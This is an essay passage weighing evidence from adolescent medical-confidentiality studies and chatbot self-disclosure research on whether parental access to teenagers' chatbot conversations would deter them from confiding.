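In *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (1997), Ford and colleagues tested whether promises of confidentiality affect what teenagers are willing to tell a doctor. They randomly assigned 562 students at three suburban high schools in California to hear one of three recordings of a visit to a doctor. The doctor promised complete confidentiality in one recording, promised it with conditions in another, and didn't mention it in the third. The students then filled in an anonymous questionnaire about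 how they would behave with that doctor.

Of the students who heard either promise, 46.5% were willing to disclose sensitive information about sex, drugs or mental health, compared with 39% of those who heard no promise. They were also more willing to seek care in future (67% compared with 53%). Because the researchers assigned the recordings at random, the promises probably caused these differences. But more than half of the students promised confidentiality still weren't willing to disclose sensitive information, so other obstacles, such as embarrassment, must matter too.

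The conditional promise is the closest match to a chatbot that sends parents only safety alerts. Of the students who heard it, 62% would have returned to the doctor, compared with 72% of those who heard the unconditional promise and 53% of those who heard none. Warning students about exceptions therefore seems to have removed about half the benefit of an unconditional promise. The 9-point gap between the conditional promise and no promise could be due to chance, given the size of the groups.

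In *Effect of mandatory parental notification on adolescent girls' use of sexual health* (2002), Reddy and colleagues surveyed 950 girls under 18 at all 33 Planned Parenthood family planning clinics in Wisconsin. They asked what the girls would do if the clinic had to tell their parents that they were seeking prescribed contraceptives. Fifty-nine percent said they would stop using some or all sexual health services, or delay tests or treatment for HIV and other infections.

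Eleven percent said they would delay or give up tests or treatment for infections, even though the survey made clear that the clinic would tell parents only about contraceptives. Some may have misread the question, and others may not have trusted the clinic to keep to the limit. Teenagers could react the same way to chatbot alerts. A girl who hears that her mother may get alerts about suicide might also stop asking the chatbot about contraception.

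A survey of 1,526 girls at publicly funded clinics in 33 states gave a less drastic picture. About 60% said their parents already knew they used the clinic, according to MDedge, a medical news site. Most said they would keep using the clinic or switch to over-the-counter contraceptives if the law required clinics to notify parents. Only about 1% said their sole reaction would be to stop having sex.

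### What happened when confidentiality ended

All three studies measured what teenagers said they would do. A girl who tells a researcher that she would never return to a clinic may go back when she needs treatment. Another who says that she trusts a doctor may be too nervous to speak openly at the appointment.

The Gillick case provides some evidence of how teenagers behave when they lose confidentiality. For ten months after the Court of Appeal's decision, English doctors could not normally give contraceptive advice to a girl under 16 without a parent's consent. According to the High Court of Justice, the number of girls under 16 who sought such advice fell from 1.7 to 1.2 per thousand residents, about 29%. Attendance didn't return to its earlier level until at least 1988, although the House of Lords had restored confidentiality in October 1985.

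These figures are somewhat weaker evidence of what happens without confidentiality than the judge in the Axon case suggested by calling them "clear and powerful". Doctors had to get parental consent during those months, so some girls may have stayed away because they expected to be refused, rather than because they feared a phone call to their mothers. The figures also lack a comparison group, and the publicity around the case may have frightened some girls or misled them about the law. Still, the slow recovery suggests that teenagers may remain wary for years after an overseer loses access. A company that stopped showing parents full logs might not regain its teenage users' trust for a long time.

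The fall in England was about half the 59% in Wisconsin, but the figures aren't directly comparable. The Wisconsin figure includes girls who would only have delayed a test, and the English one includes girls whose parents were happy to consent.

### Experiments with chatbots

Recent research shows that people readily confide in chatbots, but it provides less evidence about how this would change if they knew someone else could read the conversation. Almost all the people interviewed for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) reported telling a chatbot more when it seemed to understand them. One had talked to a chatbot at length about grieving for their father. Most took no steps to protect their privacy, though a few avoided voice conversations because they found it too easy to get absorbed and accidentally reveal something.

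*The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) compared a chatbot presented as a companion that remembered past conversations with one presented as a new stranger each time. When the first session asked for emotional disclosure, people felt more comfortable opening up to the stranger. When the first session was about facts, that difference disappeared and people enjoyed the companion more. The result suggests that some people confide more easily when they expect the chatbot to forget, which is a reason to worry about permanent logs. But a chatbot remembering a conversation is different from a parent remembering it, and the finding is about how comfortable people felt, not how much they revealed.

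In *Disclose with Care* (2026), 188 people answered a chatbot's questions about a sensitive topic. Some could then edit the transcript freely, some could edit it with AI help, and the rest couldn't edit it. Those with AI help revealed less identifying information, and their answers remained useful to the researchers. A similar tool could let Nora remove a friend's name before showing a conversation to her mother, but she could also use it to remove any mention of the lunches.

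None of these studies compared participants who were told that a parent or employer would read the conversation with participants who were told that nobody would. Researchers don't seem to have published such an experiment. They could randomly assign willing families to full logs, alerts or no access, tell the teenagers truthfully which they had, and count how many asked about sensitive subjects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one in Ford's trial, 39% against 46.5%, the researchers would need nearly 700 teenagers in each group. The researchers would also have to respond to any teenager in danger, including those whose parents had no access.

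### How far the medical evidence applies

Judging by the medical studies, some teenagers would probably tell a chatbot less if they knew a parent could read the conversation, but the studies are a poor guide to how much less. People confide in chatbots readily, so they may have more to hold back than they would with a doctor. But they may also ignore a privacy warning, since most people in the 2026 interviews took no precautions even with sensitive subjects.

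A doctor's promise of confidentiality also means more than a chatbot's. Doctors have legal duties of confidentiality and can be disciplined for breaking them, while an AI chatbot generally has no such duties, as the Special Needs Alliance (2026), a group of disability lawyers, points out. Courts can obtain chatbot conversations, and TechSpot cites a *Washington Post* review that found them in 12 public court cases over two years. A chatbot that promised Nora the same secrecy as the doctor in Ford's recording would be misleading her, even if her parents never saw the conversation.

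Staying silent can also do more harm at a clinic than with a chatbot. The English judges worried about girls who would go without contraception or leave an infection untreated. A chatbot can't examine Nora or prescribe anything, and if she doesn't ask it about her lunches, she can look up the answer elsewhere. But a teenager who would tell no one except the chatbot might lose her only prompt to see a doctor if she stayed silent there too.

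Doctors also do some of what a parent would otherwise do. If Nora tells her doctor in confidence that she has stopped eating lunch, the doctor can weigh her, ask how long it has gone on, arrange treatment and try to persuade her to tell her mother. If she tells only a chatbot and no alert goes out, perhaps no adult knows. Courts could let teenagers keep secrets from their parents partly because a doctor would hear them, and a company that wants the same confidentiality for its chatbot would need someone qualified to respond.
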